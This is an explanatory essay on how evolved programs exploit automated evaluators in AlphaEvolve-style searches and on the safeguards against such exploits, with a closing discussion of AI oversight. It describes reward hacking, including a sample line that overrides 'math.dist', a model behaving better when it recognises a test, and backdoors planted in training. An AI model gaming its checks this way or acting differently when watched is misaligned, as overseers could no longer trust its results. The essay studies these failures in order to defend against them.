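Even a low rate of exploits can make a comparison between systems misleading. Only 3 of the 120 scheduling runs ended with an exploit, but the researchers ran each system 40 times and took the best result. This made one system, AdaEvolve, appear to do 5.06 times as well as asking the model for many independent programs. The ratio fell to 1.02 once Oved and colleagues required each schedule to include all 300 transactions.

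The rate also depends on the language model. These runs used GPT-5 mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of the 118 best scheduling programs the researchers checked left out any transactions, but three of the best data-transfer plans still had false prices.

More selection doesn't always lead to more exploits. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a series of agents that repeatedly rewrote their own supporting code, with versions selected by a numerical grade. On 38 kernel tasks not used for selection, later agents exploited the evaluator less often than earlier ones. To limit this risk, the researchers had separated the signal that guided each agent's work from the one used to choose between agents. They don't know which of the rewrites caused the improvement.

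### Impossible scores and plausible ones

Some exploits are easy to notice because their scores are impossible. In the overlap problem, any score above 0.411 had to be wrong because mathematicians had proved that limit. Hardware sets similar limits for kernels. If a chip can read at most 2 terabytes per second from memory, it needs at least half a millisecond to read 1 gigabyte. If a kernel that must read that gigabyte is timed at 0.01 milliseconds, it can't have read all of it. *SOL-ExecBench* compares kernels with hardware limits of this kind.

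A perfect score can also be a warning, and the one reported in *Harmony Harness* (2026) turned out to be an artefact. A search rewrote the code that guides an AI programmer, and the score on 30 security tasks rose from 46.7 to 100 per cent. Every program appeared to work and to withstand the attacks against it.

People can be wrong about what is possible, though. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants satisfied a certain inequality. They asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out all the other pairs, but it did not rule out some of them. The evaluator was working properly, but the mathematicians had overlooked a condition in the problem. Another mathematician later proved the corrected inequalities. A surprising score is therefore a reason to investigate, but we can be sure it is false only if it beats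 a proven limit.

Exploits with plausible scores are harder to catch. In the data-transfer task, Oved and colleagues found a plan that scored 1.08 times as well as independent sampling, while the best legitimate plan scored 1.05. The plan delivered all the data, so it passed the coverage check. But the evaluator calculated the cost from prices in the plan instead of the real network's prices. Rerunning the program gave the same false cost, and the researchers found the error only by comparing the two sets of prices.

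*Harmony Harness* describes another example in a self-improving coding system called DGM. The search repeatedly produced versions that hard-coded the pattern of crashes in the search tasks. These versions were right often enough to be accepted, but none of DGM's improvement carried over to new tasks. Pelleriti and colleagues saw the same kind of failure when public contest scores rose and private ones fell.

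Real mathematical records can be as small as these false gains. AlphaEvolve lowered the best known upper bound in Paul Erdős's minimum overlap problem from about 0.380927 to 0.380924. An integration error of three millionths would have produced the same apparent record, and nobody could have detected the error from the score alone.

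## Safeguards against exploitation

People can't always recognise an exploit by its score, but they can make exploits harder by running several different checks on each candidate. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describes three. The harness inspects a candidate's code without running it, then runs it in an isolated environment to test whether it works, and finally measures how well it works. Code that fails the inspection gets a huge penalty, such as minus a trillion, and never runs.

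### Before the code runs

The simplest precaution is to let the search change very little of the program. FunSearch's language model writes one function inside a fixed skeleton, and AlphaEvolve is allowed to edit only marked blocks of a program. A language model can still change code outside those blocks, so Google Cloud advises checking that the rest of the program matches the original.

This comparison stops a candidate from rewriting the scoring code in the file, but Python also lets a program change other code while it runs. Suppose an evaluator for sphere arrangements measures distances with `math.dist`, a standard library function. A candidate could include this line in its own block:

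`math.dist = lambda p, q: 2`

If the evaluator runs in the same process, every distance is now 2 and every arrangement looks valid, although the text outside the block hasn't changed.

Google Cloud also recommends rejecting programs that use certain Python features, including `eval` and `exec`, which run text as code, and `setattr`, which changes an object's attributes. The check examines the program's syntax tree, a map of its structure, so it doesn't reject a program for having a forbidden word in a comment. But a list like this stops only the methods that somebody thought of, and the line above uses none of the listed features.

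Isolating the candidate from the evaluator is more thorough. The candidate runs in one process and returns plain data, such as a list of coordinates, which the evaluator scores in another process. The evaluator has its own copy of `math.dist`, so the candidate's changes to that function don't affect the scoring. Google's starter tutorial runs candidates on the user's machine in a "local exec() sandbox". Python's `exec` provides no isolation by itself, so the protection depends on how the user sets up the rest of the sandbox.

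Isolating a candidate program stops it from tampering with the evaluator's code, but doesn't fix flaws in the evaluator's logic. For example, if an evaluator accepts distances that are only roughly equal, a program in any sandbox can pass by returning a polygon whose distances differ by less than the tolerance.

Another safeguard is to keep the scoring code in a separate file that the language model can't see, as Google Cloud advises. By default, the model sees only the blocks it may edit, but for complicated tasks Google Cloud recommends showing it the surrounding program. Any scoring code left there would then become part of the prompt. The evaluator's error messages can also go into later prompts. If a message includes the right answer to a failed test, the next candidate can simply contain that answer.

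### During the run

If a candidate program makes random choices, its score varies from run to run, and a search over thousands of candidates will keep those that scored well by luck. Google Cloud therefore recommends fixing random seeds, so that a program draws the same "random" numbers every time, and running each candidate twice on the same input to confirm that the output is identical.

A stored answer passes this determinism test because it never changes. A program that keeps state between calls can also pass. For example, it could count how many times the evaluator has called it before and return half of that count, rounded down. The first two calls would return 0, the next two would return 1, and so on, so each pair would match even though the output depends on the program's history. Starting a fresh process for every call would prevent this.

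If a fixed seed also generates the test inputs, every candidate is tested on the same inputs, and the search can fit its programs to them. The winning program therefore needs another test with new seeds.

Time and memory limits keep a broken candidate from holding up the search. Google Cloud recommends a cut-off of 30 minutes or less, after which the evaluator should stop the program and report a score such as −100,000. Google Cloud also warns that a program that finishes in microseconds has probably hard-coded its answer. This is a useful rule of thumb, but a correct routine for sorting three numbers takes even less time, and a program with a stored answer could wait a second before returning it.

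### Penalties and partial credit

Google's advice on invalid candidates is less consistent. According to Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, a wrong or infeasible candidate should get a failure score however little time or resources it uses, and this strict rule is the "primary defense" against gaming. But Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, so that a program that passes four of five tests scores 0.8. It also suggests expressing even hard constraints as penalties.

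Partial credit gives the search more guidance, but as in the earlier graph example, an exploit may raise the score by more than the penalty lowers it. Suppose the score is a program's speed-up minus 100 times the share of tests it fails. A correct program that runs twice as fast as the original scores 2. A program that runs 40 times as fast because it skips the hardest of five tests scores 40 − 20 = 20. Doubling the penalty weight to 200 lowers its score to 0, but a program that skips the same test and runs 60 times as fast would still score 20.

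Google Cloud recommends raising the penalty weight substantially and, if that fails, telling the language model that such solutions are invalid. Neither step is guaranteed to work, because no fixed weight is safe if the gain from cheating has no upper limit, and the model may not follow the instruction. A customer can use partial credit to steer the search but still accept a final candidate only if it passes every test.

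Goals that nobody can write as a formula are harder to protect from exploitation. Google Cloud warns that a language model's grades are "quick to reward-hack". It instead proposes having an expert compare outputs in pairs and fitting a simple statistical model to predict which one the expert prefers. The fitted model always gives the same output the same score. But the search may produce outputs unlike any the expert compared, and the model can only guess at their scores.

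### After the search

A held-out test catches programs that overfit the inputs used in the search, but only if the search doesn't use the held-out inputs. If someone tries 50 finalists on the held-out inputs and keeps the best, those inputs have become part of the selection, and the winning score is partly due to luck. The held-out test also usually runs in the same evaluator as the search, so a program that exploits an evaluator bug on every input will pass again.

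An independent checker can catch that kind of exploit. It is a second program, ideally written without looking at the first, that examines only the finished object. The two programs are unlikely to contain the same programming mistake, but both will be wrong if they follow the same faulty specification. In the data-transfer task, for example, a second program that also took its prices from the plan would have calculated the same false cost.

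People can also inspect the highest-scoring result. The mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* found it inefficient to read the evolved programs, which could run to more than 1,000 lines. They mostly looked at the objects the programs built, often as pictures, and checked whether the score had risen by more than rounding error or chance could explain. A picture would reveal polygon corners that should be separate but are squeezed into a cluster, but not two spheres overlapping by a trillionth.

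Publication also lets people outside the project look for mistakes. Georgiev and colleagues released a repository of their problems, with code for some of the experiments. Random choices make a search hard to repeat exactly, though the researchers expect that enough runs would reproduce their results. Readers can verify a finished construction by rerunning the check, without repeating the search.

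### A fast checker and a slow one

The most reliable check may be too slow to run on every candidate. Google Cloud suggests using a faster check to guide the search and saving the slow one for the best candidates. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, had AlphaEvolve write the faster check.

They were looking for gadgets, the finite structures used in hardness proofs. A gadget translates one condition from a problem already known to be hard into a small piece of another problem. In an older example they describe, a condition on three yes-or-no variables becomes ten simpler conditions with one extra variable. If the original condition holds, some value of the extra variable satisfies seven of the ten. If it doesn't, no value satisfies more than six. The gadget has only four yes-or-no variables, so a program can check it by trying all 16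 combinations.

The gadget for MAX-4-CUT, the version of MAX-k-CUT with four groups, was much larger. It had 19 variables with four possible values each, giving 4¹⁹ (about 275 billion) combinations. The researchers started with a checker that tried every combination and asked AlphaEvolve to speed it up. The score was the largest number of variables that the checker could handle in one second on average.

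A checker that gives wrong answers can be much faster than a correct one, so this search could favor incorrect checkers. The researchers tested each new checker on artificial networks from 20 random models and had a separate language model judge whether its code was correct. Either safeguard alone let incorrect checkers through, but the researchers read the code and found that using both was enough to exclude them.

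For the largest networks, brute force was too slow to compute the correct answers for these tests, so the researchers used answers from earlier evolved checkers. An undetected error in one checker could therefore have passed to the next.

The final MAX-4-CUT checker was 10,000 times as fast as brute force on the 19-variable gadget because it skipped sets of combinations once it had ruled out that any could beat the best one found so far. Checking a gadget took about a second, so brute force would have needed roughly three hours. A checker for MAX-3-CUT, the version with three groups, was faster by a similar factor on 14 variables because it used a fast numerical library for most of the work.

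The researchers rechecked the final gadgets by brute force, so the theorems don't depend on these fast checkers. The recheck would have exposed any bad gadget that a fast checker had rated too highly. If a fast checker had rated a good gadget too low, the search might have missed it, but this would not have produced a false theorem.

The paper also covers the metric travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places when a detour is never shorter than the direct route. These are the main results:

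| Problem | Earlier result | New result |
|---|---|---|
| MAX-4-CUT | 0.9883 | 0.987 |
| MAX-3-CUT, using gadgets | 0.9853 | 0.9649 |
| Metric travelling salesman | 117/116 | 111/110 |

The first figure in the last column means that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than about 98.7 per cent of the best possible number of edges between groups. For the two MAX-CUT problems, a lower figure is a stronger result. For the travelling salesman problem, a higher ratio is stronger because it rules out algorithms that guarantee a trip within that ratio of the shortest. The MAX-3-CUT result doesn't beat the overall record of 16/17 (about 0.941), which came from a different kind of proof.

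The brute-force check covers the gadgets but not the arguments that turn them into theorems. People wrote those arguments, and for the travelling salesman problem they first had to reorganise an existing proof so that a program could test the gadget separately. Other readers are the main safeguard against errors in these arguments. The researchers thank the computer scientist Uri Feige for finding an error in an earlier version of their appendix, in a section on bounds they had derived without AlphaEvolve.

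Sometimes changing what a candidate includes makes the slow check unnecessary. In another problem, Nagda and colleagues wanted graphs in which some division of the points into two groups cuts a large share of the edges. Finding the best division takes exponential time, so they had AlphaEvolve submit a division with each graph and scored the share of edges that division cut. The score may be lower than the graph's true maximum but cannot be higher. With this method and a similar one for a related problem, they found useful graphs with up to 163 points, compared with 12 in earlier work.

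### A perfect score without a proof

A slow, simple checker can settle a result only if it can cover every case. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) used AlphaEvolve on a problem in algebraic geometry that has infinitely many cases.

A singularity is a point where a curve or surface isn't smooth, such as a crossing or a sharp tip. Mathematicians try to remove singularities with a series of *blow-ups*, which are changes of coordinates that pull the shape apart at such points. To prove that the series ends, they look for a *ranking function*, which gives each stage a value that falls with every blow-up and can't fall forever.

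Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that blow-ups can always remove singularities over number systems such as the real or complex numbers. When Bérczi wrote, the question was still open in four or more dimensions for systems based on arithmetic modulo a prime. Values that decrease in Hironaka's setting can stall or increase in those systems.

Bérczi searched for a ranking function in a deliberately simplified simulator, which keeps only the exponents of each polynomial and chooses every blow-up by a fixed rule. At each stage the simulator computes 26 numbers, and the candidate function turns them into a rank. Language models wrote much of the harness, which Bérczi then repeatedly checked and corrected. Because ranks can stall, the evaluator required the rank to reach a new low at least once every five steps, rather than fall at every step. It stopped after 30 steps.

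Bérczi ran about eleven experiments, each lasting three hours to two days. In the first few, some functions exploited a feature that revealed the number of blow-ups so far. A function that returns minus the step number falls at every step, even if the process never ends.

Bérczi restricted the features to facts about the current stage and added a determinism test that ran each function twice on the same features. The test rules out randomness and some kinds of hidden memory, but it wouldn't have stopped this exploit on its own, because a function of the step number gives the same output whenever it gets the same step number. Stopping the exploit required removing the step counter from the inputs.

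An early test set mixed many kinds of singularity, and a typical best function solved only 14 cases. Bérczi then focused on 71 cases in four dimensions with arithmetic modulo 3. After 26 hours, AlphaEvolve found a function that passed all 71. Bérczi rewrote it in a simpler form, but GPT-5.2 Pro helped find a polynomial on which this form failed.

The next experiment produced a function whose ranks were lists of five whole numbers. It also passed all 71 cases, and GPT-5.2 Pro again found a counterexample:

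z³ + x¹² + y⁶ + w⁹y⁴ + x⁹y⁸w¹⁰

The evaluator compares ranks in dictionary order, so a later number matters only if all the earlier ones are equal. On this polynomial, the rank soon reached (3, 915, 522, 5000, 220). Five steps later it was (3, 999, 511, 4770, 210). The last three numbers had fallen, but 999 is higher than 915, so the new rank counted as worse. None of the steps in between had set a new best either, which broke the five-step rule.

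Bérczi added this counterexample and 28 other cases, bringing the total to 100, and restarted the search from the function that had failed. About four hours later, AlphaEvolve found a function that passed all 100.

Bérczi conjectured that this function works more generally. The family contains infinitely many polynomials, and nobody has shown that a function that works on these 100 must work on the rest. By contrast, passing AlphaDev's 13 tests proved that a sorting program was correct, because every possible input has the same order pattern as one of the test inputs.

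Bérczi chose the 71 cases for their difficulty, not at random. The polynomial z³ + x⁶ + y⁶ + w⁶ appears nine times, mostly with its terms in different orders to test how the simulator breaks ties. Even with a random sample, a function that fails on 4 per cent of singularities would have about a 1 in 18 chance of passing all 71 tests. All the cases also guided the search, so none could serve as a held-out test.

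Another gap is that, by the published rules, the simulator would run forever without the 30-step limit on any polynomial with a term that is a power of z alone. One of the 71 cases, z³ + x⁶ + w⁶, is an example. Each blow-up lowers the exponent of x or w by 3, so only z³ is left after four steps. The next step doubles the exponent of z to 6 and then subtracts 3, which gives z³ again. This repeats until the evaluator reaches the limit.

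During these repeats, the simulator still updates a running total of what the blow-ups have contributed, which grows by 3 each time. The total is one of the 26 features, and all three functions with perfect scores use it to lower the rank. In this case it works as a step counter, much like the one Bérczi had removed. Bérczi included such features because real methods for removing singularities also keep a record of past blow-ups. A rank made of whole numbers can't keep falling forever, so without the step limit, neither of the whole-number functions could pass this case.

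### Why simulators need more protection

AlphaTensor needed few of these safeguards. Its candidates are lists of small integers, so they can't replace a library function, return an unexpected type or store data between calls. The evaluator compares every cell of the tensor exactly, which leaves no tolerance or untested input to exploit. A mistake in the evaluator could still let an incorrect algorithm through, but anyone can write the same comparison in a few lines of code and run it on the published list.

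A simulator can go wrong in many more places. The candidates it evaluates are usually programs, which need to be isolated, tested for determinism and given time limits. The simulator tests them on a limited number of scenarios, so the winner needs to be tested again on held-out scenarios. The simulator also leaves out parts of the real system, and an independent checker based on the same simplified model would leave out the same parts.

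Novikov and colleagues could measure the effect of Google's scheduling formula in real data centres as a final check. There is no equivalent check for ranking functions tested in Bérczi's simulator. The simulator discards the coefficients and uses only a rough version of the geometry, so even if someone proved that a ranking function works on every polynomial in the simulator, they would still need to prove that it works on real singularities.

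## What made these domains checkable, and what follows for oversight elsewhere

AlphaTensor's evaluator proves that an algorithm is correct, while the simulator for Google's data centres only estimates how well a scheduling rule will do. Five conditions explain most of the difference in how far people can trust a pass:

1. People wrote the whole specification in advance.
2. The candidate, or its measured behaviour, showed everything that mattered.
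3. The check was cheap enough to repeat on every candidate.
4. The check stayed sound under selection, so a harder search for high scores didn't let invalid candidates through.
5. People could catch a mistake before it did harm.

### Applying the conditions

Matrix multiplication comes close to meeting all five. Few other problems start with such a clear specification. The mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* settled many details only after seeing some results, and the evaluators that an AI assistant drafted for them were sometimes wrong at first. In practice, the specification has to be complete before the final run, but people may need several flawed runs to complete it, and they can do so only if they recognise that the results are flawed.

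The AI researcher Jason Wei gives a similar list in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), where he argues that AI will learn to solve any solvable task that is easy to verify. By his criteria, everyone should agree on which solutions are good, and the check should take seconds, run on many solutions at once, track quality closely and rank one solution above another.

Wei's list describes what AI can learn to do, but meeting its conditions isn't enough to make a particular answer trustworthy. An evaluator with a bug that affects one candidate in 100,000 tracks quality very closely, but a search through a million candidates will probably still choose one that scored well only because of the bug. Wei's list also leaves out the harm a wrong answer could do.

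This is how the five conditions apply to four kinds of result from these systems and to two harder cases:

| Candidate | Specification complete? | Everything visible? | Cheap to repeat? | Sound under selection? | Mistakes caught before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix algorithm | Yes, one identity | Yes, apart from speed and rounding | Yes | Yes, in exact arithmetic | Yes, anyone can recheck it |
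| Sorting routine | Yes for the output, less so for side effects | Output yes, speed on other machines no | Yes | Yes for the order, no for speed | Mostly, through code review |
| Packing heuristic | Yes for valid packings, but "good" depends on the items | Only on the lists tested | Yes | Yes for validity, no for the average | Mostly, and a bad rule only wastes bins |
| Scheduling rule | Mostly | Only in simulation, until people deploy it | Yes, in simulation | Yes for validity, no for quality | Mostly, through tests on newer records |
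| Safety classifier | Partly, through labelled examples | No, future attacks are unknown | Yes | No | Not always, since a missed attack gets through |
| Claim that a model is honest | No | No | Only for substitutes | No | Not reliably |

The last row fails because honesty depends on more than a model's answers. Suppose a model truthfully answers 10,000 questions whose answers the testers know. An honest model would do this, but so would a model that lies only when nobody can check. More questions of the same kind can't distinguish the two. Training a model until it passes such a test may favour either one.

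Researchers do have substitutes. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), describes the best measure he knows of, which he calls very imperfect but useful. An AI agent tries to provoke a model into misbehaving, for example by threatening to shut it down, and another model judges the transcript. The model being tested might recognise the test and behave better than usual. Anthropic saw early signs of this, and removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. The resulting model was less aware and better behaved, which is some evidence that its good scores weren't mainly due to recognising the test. The method still measures only behaviour in invented scenarios, and is far from a proof of honesty.

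### Inert objects and running code

FunSearch's set of 512 vectors is inert, and all its mathematical properties follow from the list of vectors. If someone later wants to know whether the set is symmetric, a program can check the list. The code that built the set may be strange, but nobody has to run it again.

Code that people will run is harder to certify because it affects the machine it runs on, receives inputs the evaluator never tried, and may have properties the evaluator didn't score. AlphaDev's sort 4 program overwrites a register without declaring this to the compiler, and the encryption code that AlphaEvolve sped up would fail if later changes let a value exceed 255. A test that checks only current outputs would miss both problems.

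Deliberate faults could be much harder to find. Suppose a routine fails only when its input is one particular 64-bit number. A billion random tests would have about a 1 in 18 billion chance of including that number.

Reviewers could read the code instead, but Leike doubts that this is always easier than writing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, his 2022 essay on OpenAI's approach, he considers code that might attack the machine it runs on. Reviewers can't safely run such code, and might do better to rewrite it from scratch. He also notes that an attacker can plant a backdoor in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know this trick could read the training code and miss the flaw.

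Leike cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given behavioural property, such as never sending data to a stranger. But reviewers don't have to accept arbitrary programs. AlphaDev's sorting routines are programs, but the correctness argument works because they only move and compare numbers. Google's scheduling formula takes two ratios and returns a number, so engineers can read all of it. In both cases, people made checking easier by limiting what a candidate could be, which also prevents the search from finding anything outside those limits.

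### A short check for a famous conjecture

In July 2026, a general-purpose language model helped settle a well-known problem, the Jacobian conjecture, and people could check the result with ordinary algebra. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the conjecture was false. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, he had used the company's model Fable 5.

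The conjecture is about maps that take several complex numbers and return the same number of outputs, each a polynomial in the inputs. One such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Another polynomial map undoes it by sending (x, y) to (x − y², y).

A map's *Jacobian determinant* describes how the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant isn't zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo the whole map. In particular, no two points, however far apart, could land in the same place.

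Terence Tao gives the counterexample on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It sends (x, y, z) to these three outputs:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To check it, a reader needs to confirm two facts. One is that different points have the same output. At (0, 0, −1/4), almost every term is zero and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The outputs are:

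- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), so three different points land in the same place.

The other fact is that the determinant is −2 everywhere. To compute it, a program works out how quickly each output changes with each input. This gives nine expressions, which form a 3 × 3 grid. When x = 0, the grid is simple:

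| | Change with x | Change with y | Change with z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 3yz + 7y³ | 8y | 1 |
| Second output | 3z + 12y² | 1 | 0 |
| Third output | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A 3 × 3 determinant adds and subtracts six products, each with one entry from every row and column. Here only 1 × 1 × 2 is non-zero, and it has a minus sign, so the determinant is −2. For other values of x, the expressions are longer, but everything except −2 cancels after expansion.

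Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short code for the check in the algebra software Mathematica. Exact calculations at 6,859 points would also prove that the determinant is always −2. It is a polynomial of degree at most 18, so if it equals −2 at every point of a 19 × 19 × 19 grid, it equals −2 everywhere.

On the day of the announcement, people also published formal proofs. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map in the proof checker Isabelle and noted that others had already done so in Lean. They also wrote that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had prompted the question.

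Finding the map was much harder than checking it. A degree-18 polynomial in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, and all of them must be zero, while a degree-seven map has only 360 coefficients to adjust. (Tao's post gives 1,299 equations, apparently a slip, and compares them with the 120 coefficients of a single output.) Tao concludes that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find such a map.

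The check also came before the explanation. Mathematicians later traced the map to the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial while the other two form the quadratic, so three points share an output. A small change to the cubic doesn't mix up the factors, so the map is still one-to-one near each of these points. Tao showed that a suitable three-dimensional slice of this multiplication gives the counterexample, but he has no completely satisfactory geometric reason why the slice has the right shape.

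The certificate is valid even when a general language model produced the answer and nobody yet understands it. But mathematicians had written the specification long before, and the answer was an inert object, a map that fits in three lines. The map does not settle the conjecture in two dimensions, which is still open.

### AlphaEvolve designs a safety classifier

AI companies also use automatic evaluators in safety work, where the goal is harder to specify. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect people who ask Google's Gemini model for help with cyberattacks. A second language model could read every request, but that is expensive. A *probe* is a much smaller classifier that reads the numbers Gemini computes internally as it processes a request.

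AlphaEvolve started from an existing design called an attention probe and generated and tested about 2,500 others. The evaluator trained each design and scored it on a weighted mixture of missed attacks and false alarms on labelled examples. The score left out jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and very long harmless prompts.

On separate test data, AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap between the starting probe and the best possible one. The table compares its final design with the probe the researchers designed by hand and chose for further experiments:

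| Test result | Starting probe | AlphaEvolve | Hand-designed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall weighted error | 3.53% | 2.53% | 2.64% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 87.88% | 4.76% | 3.03% |
| Missed known jailbreaks | 2.40% | 11.28% | 2.41% |
| Missed jailbreaks written by Gemini | 43.39% | 27.61% | 42.46% |
| False alarms on very long harmless prompts | 0.0% | 1.72% | 1.23% |

The starting probe averages over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request can get lost among hundreds of thousands of words of harmless code. AlphaEvolve's designs instead respond to the most suspicious parts, which probably explains most of the improvement on long prompts. The researchers had come up with the same idea themselves, and they found no significant difference in overall error between AlphaEvolve's probe and their own.

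AlphaEvolve's final probe has a serious weakness that the overall error doesn't show. It misses known jailbreaks more than four times as often as the starting probe, and a design from earlier in the run missed 42.28 per cent of them. One would expect this decline when a search ignores something that its score leaves out, but it isn't inevitable, because the final probe got better at catching the jailbreaks that Gemini wrote.

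Kramár and colleagues also ran into problems with the evaluator. Some random starting points lead to better scores than others, and they think a large early improvement came partly from luck. They reduced this noise by training each design several times. In a related search for better jailbreaks, AlphaEvolve sometimes wrote prompts so long that they crashed the server, because the evaluator counted a missing response as a success. The researchers changed the evaluator to count a missing response as a failure.

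Late in the probe search, the best programs began to include odd comments about "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators". The likely cause was an instruction to suggest ideas that were "crazy with a capital C". The comments don't affect how a probe works, but they make the code harder for reviewers to understand.

The researchers recommend starting with small runs and tracking measures that the search doesn't optimise. When those measures lag behind the score, someone has to find out why and improve the evaluator before the next run. The researchers consider the method promising for safety problems that people can express as one or a few numbers. But none of the probes or language models they tested caught every known jailbreak, and attackers can keep changing their methods after the tests.

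### Is checking generally easier?

Some researchers hope to oversee much more capable AI in the same way, by having AI systems do most of the research on alignment and having people check it. This would work best if checking work is generally easier than producing it, which Leike argued in 2022.

Leike's evidence goes well beyond formal problems. Sports fans can tell who is winning without being able to play as well as the athletes. Buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and employers can judge work in less time than it takes to do.

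Research is a harder test. Leike's example is NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. In an experiment, separate committees still agreed 77 per cent of the time on whether to accept a paper.

This figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time, mostly by rejecting the same papers. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since reviewers may make the same mistakes. Leike limits his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

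He also argues, independently of these numbers, that if alignment research were as hard to check as to produce, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else. Human research would then be in trouble even without AI.

Leike recognises exceptions to the rule that work is easier to check than to produce. Signing your name is easier than checking whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising the result as an encrypted dog. Deliberately misleading work may also be much harder to check than honest work. Wei adds that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that it would take years to find out whether a proposed diet of bison and broccoli is good for people.

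The results from AlphaTensor and its successors fit Leike's view, but they are weak evidence that checking an answer is generally easier than finding one. The researchers picked those problems because they were easy to check.

Easier review may also not be enough. A review that takes one-hundredth of the effort is worthwhile if mistakes do little harm, but inadequate if one missed mistake could be a disaster. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify that a site like Instagram works properly, but a layperson can see only whether the photos load, not whether strangers can read private messages.

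Wei argues more convincingly that people can make checking easier by preparing in advance. An answer key lets anyone mark a hard maths problem, and good test cases do the same for code. Writing an evaluator is this kind of preparation, and it is most useful when a search will run the evaluator millions of times.

### When nobody can say what to check

John Wentworth, a critic of this plan, thinks the problems start before any checking. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he compares the people in charge to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The client doesn't understand what is possible, so a more skilled expert won't help. Worse, such a client may be happy with a bad result. People usually improve a product by noticing faults and fixing them, and that method doesn't work when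 they can't tell that something is wrong.

Wentworth extends the argument to ordinary life in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which responds to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Wentworth believes most things in his house have flaws he would have paid to avoid if he had known what to look for. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice.

The discussion below that post gives examples that no evaluator could handle at present. Nobody can write a program that decides which fridge is best for someone's long-term values, even with unlimited computing power, because people can't state those values precisely. A customer who orders software could in principle demand a formal proof that it does what they want, but stating what they want in a formal language may take as much work as writing the software.

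FunSearch's Weibull packing rule did badly on other item sizes, which is a mild example of Wentworth's problem. The specification was wrong for anyone who wanted a generally good rule, and the score did not reveal this. The probe search had a similar gap, because its score left out jailbreaks.

But these cases also count against the strongest version of Wentworth's argument. Other researchers found the packing rule's weakness by trying more datasets, and Kramár and colleagues found their probe's weakness with a separate jailbreak test. Both groups needed a second measure that could give a different result from the score, and enough knowledge to choose it, but not a complete specification at the start. Wentworth partly allows for this, since he thinks even incomplete expertise helps a client.

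Alignment research has fewer such measures. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge what he calls "number-go-up" work, such as the probe search, by whether a clear measurement improved. Normal science is harder to judge, and conceptual arguments are harder still. Carlsmith takes some comfort in other fields having evaluation problems too, because that will bring money and effort to solving them. But he thinks alignment may be especially hard to evaluate, and that mistakes in other fields may matter less.

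Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more worried. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that alignment research involves many "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and which humans judge in systematically flawed ways. AI systems doing this research could therefore produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without intending to deceive. Even if each piece of research were correct, people might combine the pieces into an overconfident conclusion.

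Leike conceded part of this in 2026, writing that Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. He still thinks automation can achieve a lot, because researchers have found ways to measure several areas of alignment. In other areas, they could write a detailed marking scheme, let AI systems optimise for it, and fix it whenever the systems find a loophole. AI systems could also repeat the most interesting experiments many times.

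A reader's reply below *Alignment is not solved* points out a weakness in this plan. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of the same model, or closely related models, do the work and check it, they may all miss the same error. The reply adds that the whole process involves judgement, down to choosing what to plot, so people can't isolate the parts that depend on judgement and review only those.

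Ordinary evaluators can share an error in the same way, as with the false prices in the data-transfer task. Repeating an experiment reduces the risk of being misled by a chance result, but it doesn't correct a mistake in the question the experiment was meant to answer.

### Were the results superhuman?

So far, most of the results have been within reach of human experts, as Gómez-Serrano said of AlphaEvolve's improvements. Tao told Quanta Magazine that current AI models are very good at searching long lists of problems for "low-hanging fruit", a task people find tedious. The advantage was mostly speed and the number of fields a small team could cover.

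Other results support this. A carefully tuned random search matched AlphaDev on three short sorts, and a much simpler rule beat FunSearch's at bin packing. The hand-designed probe was about as good as AlphaEvolve's. The Jacobian counterexample is the clearest exception, because it settled a famous problem that experts had failed to solve.

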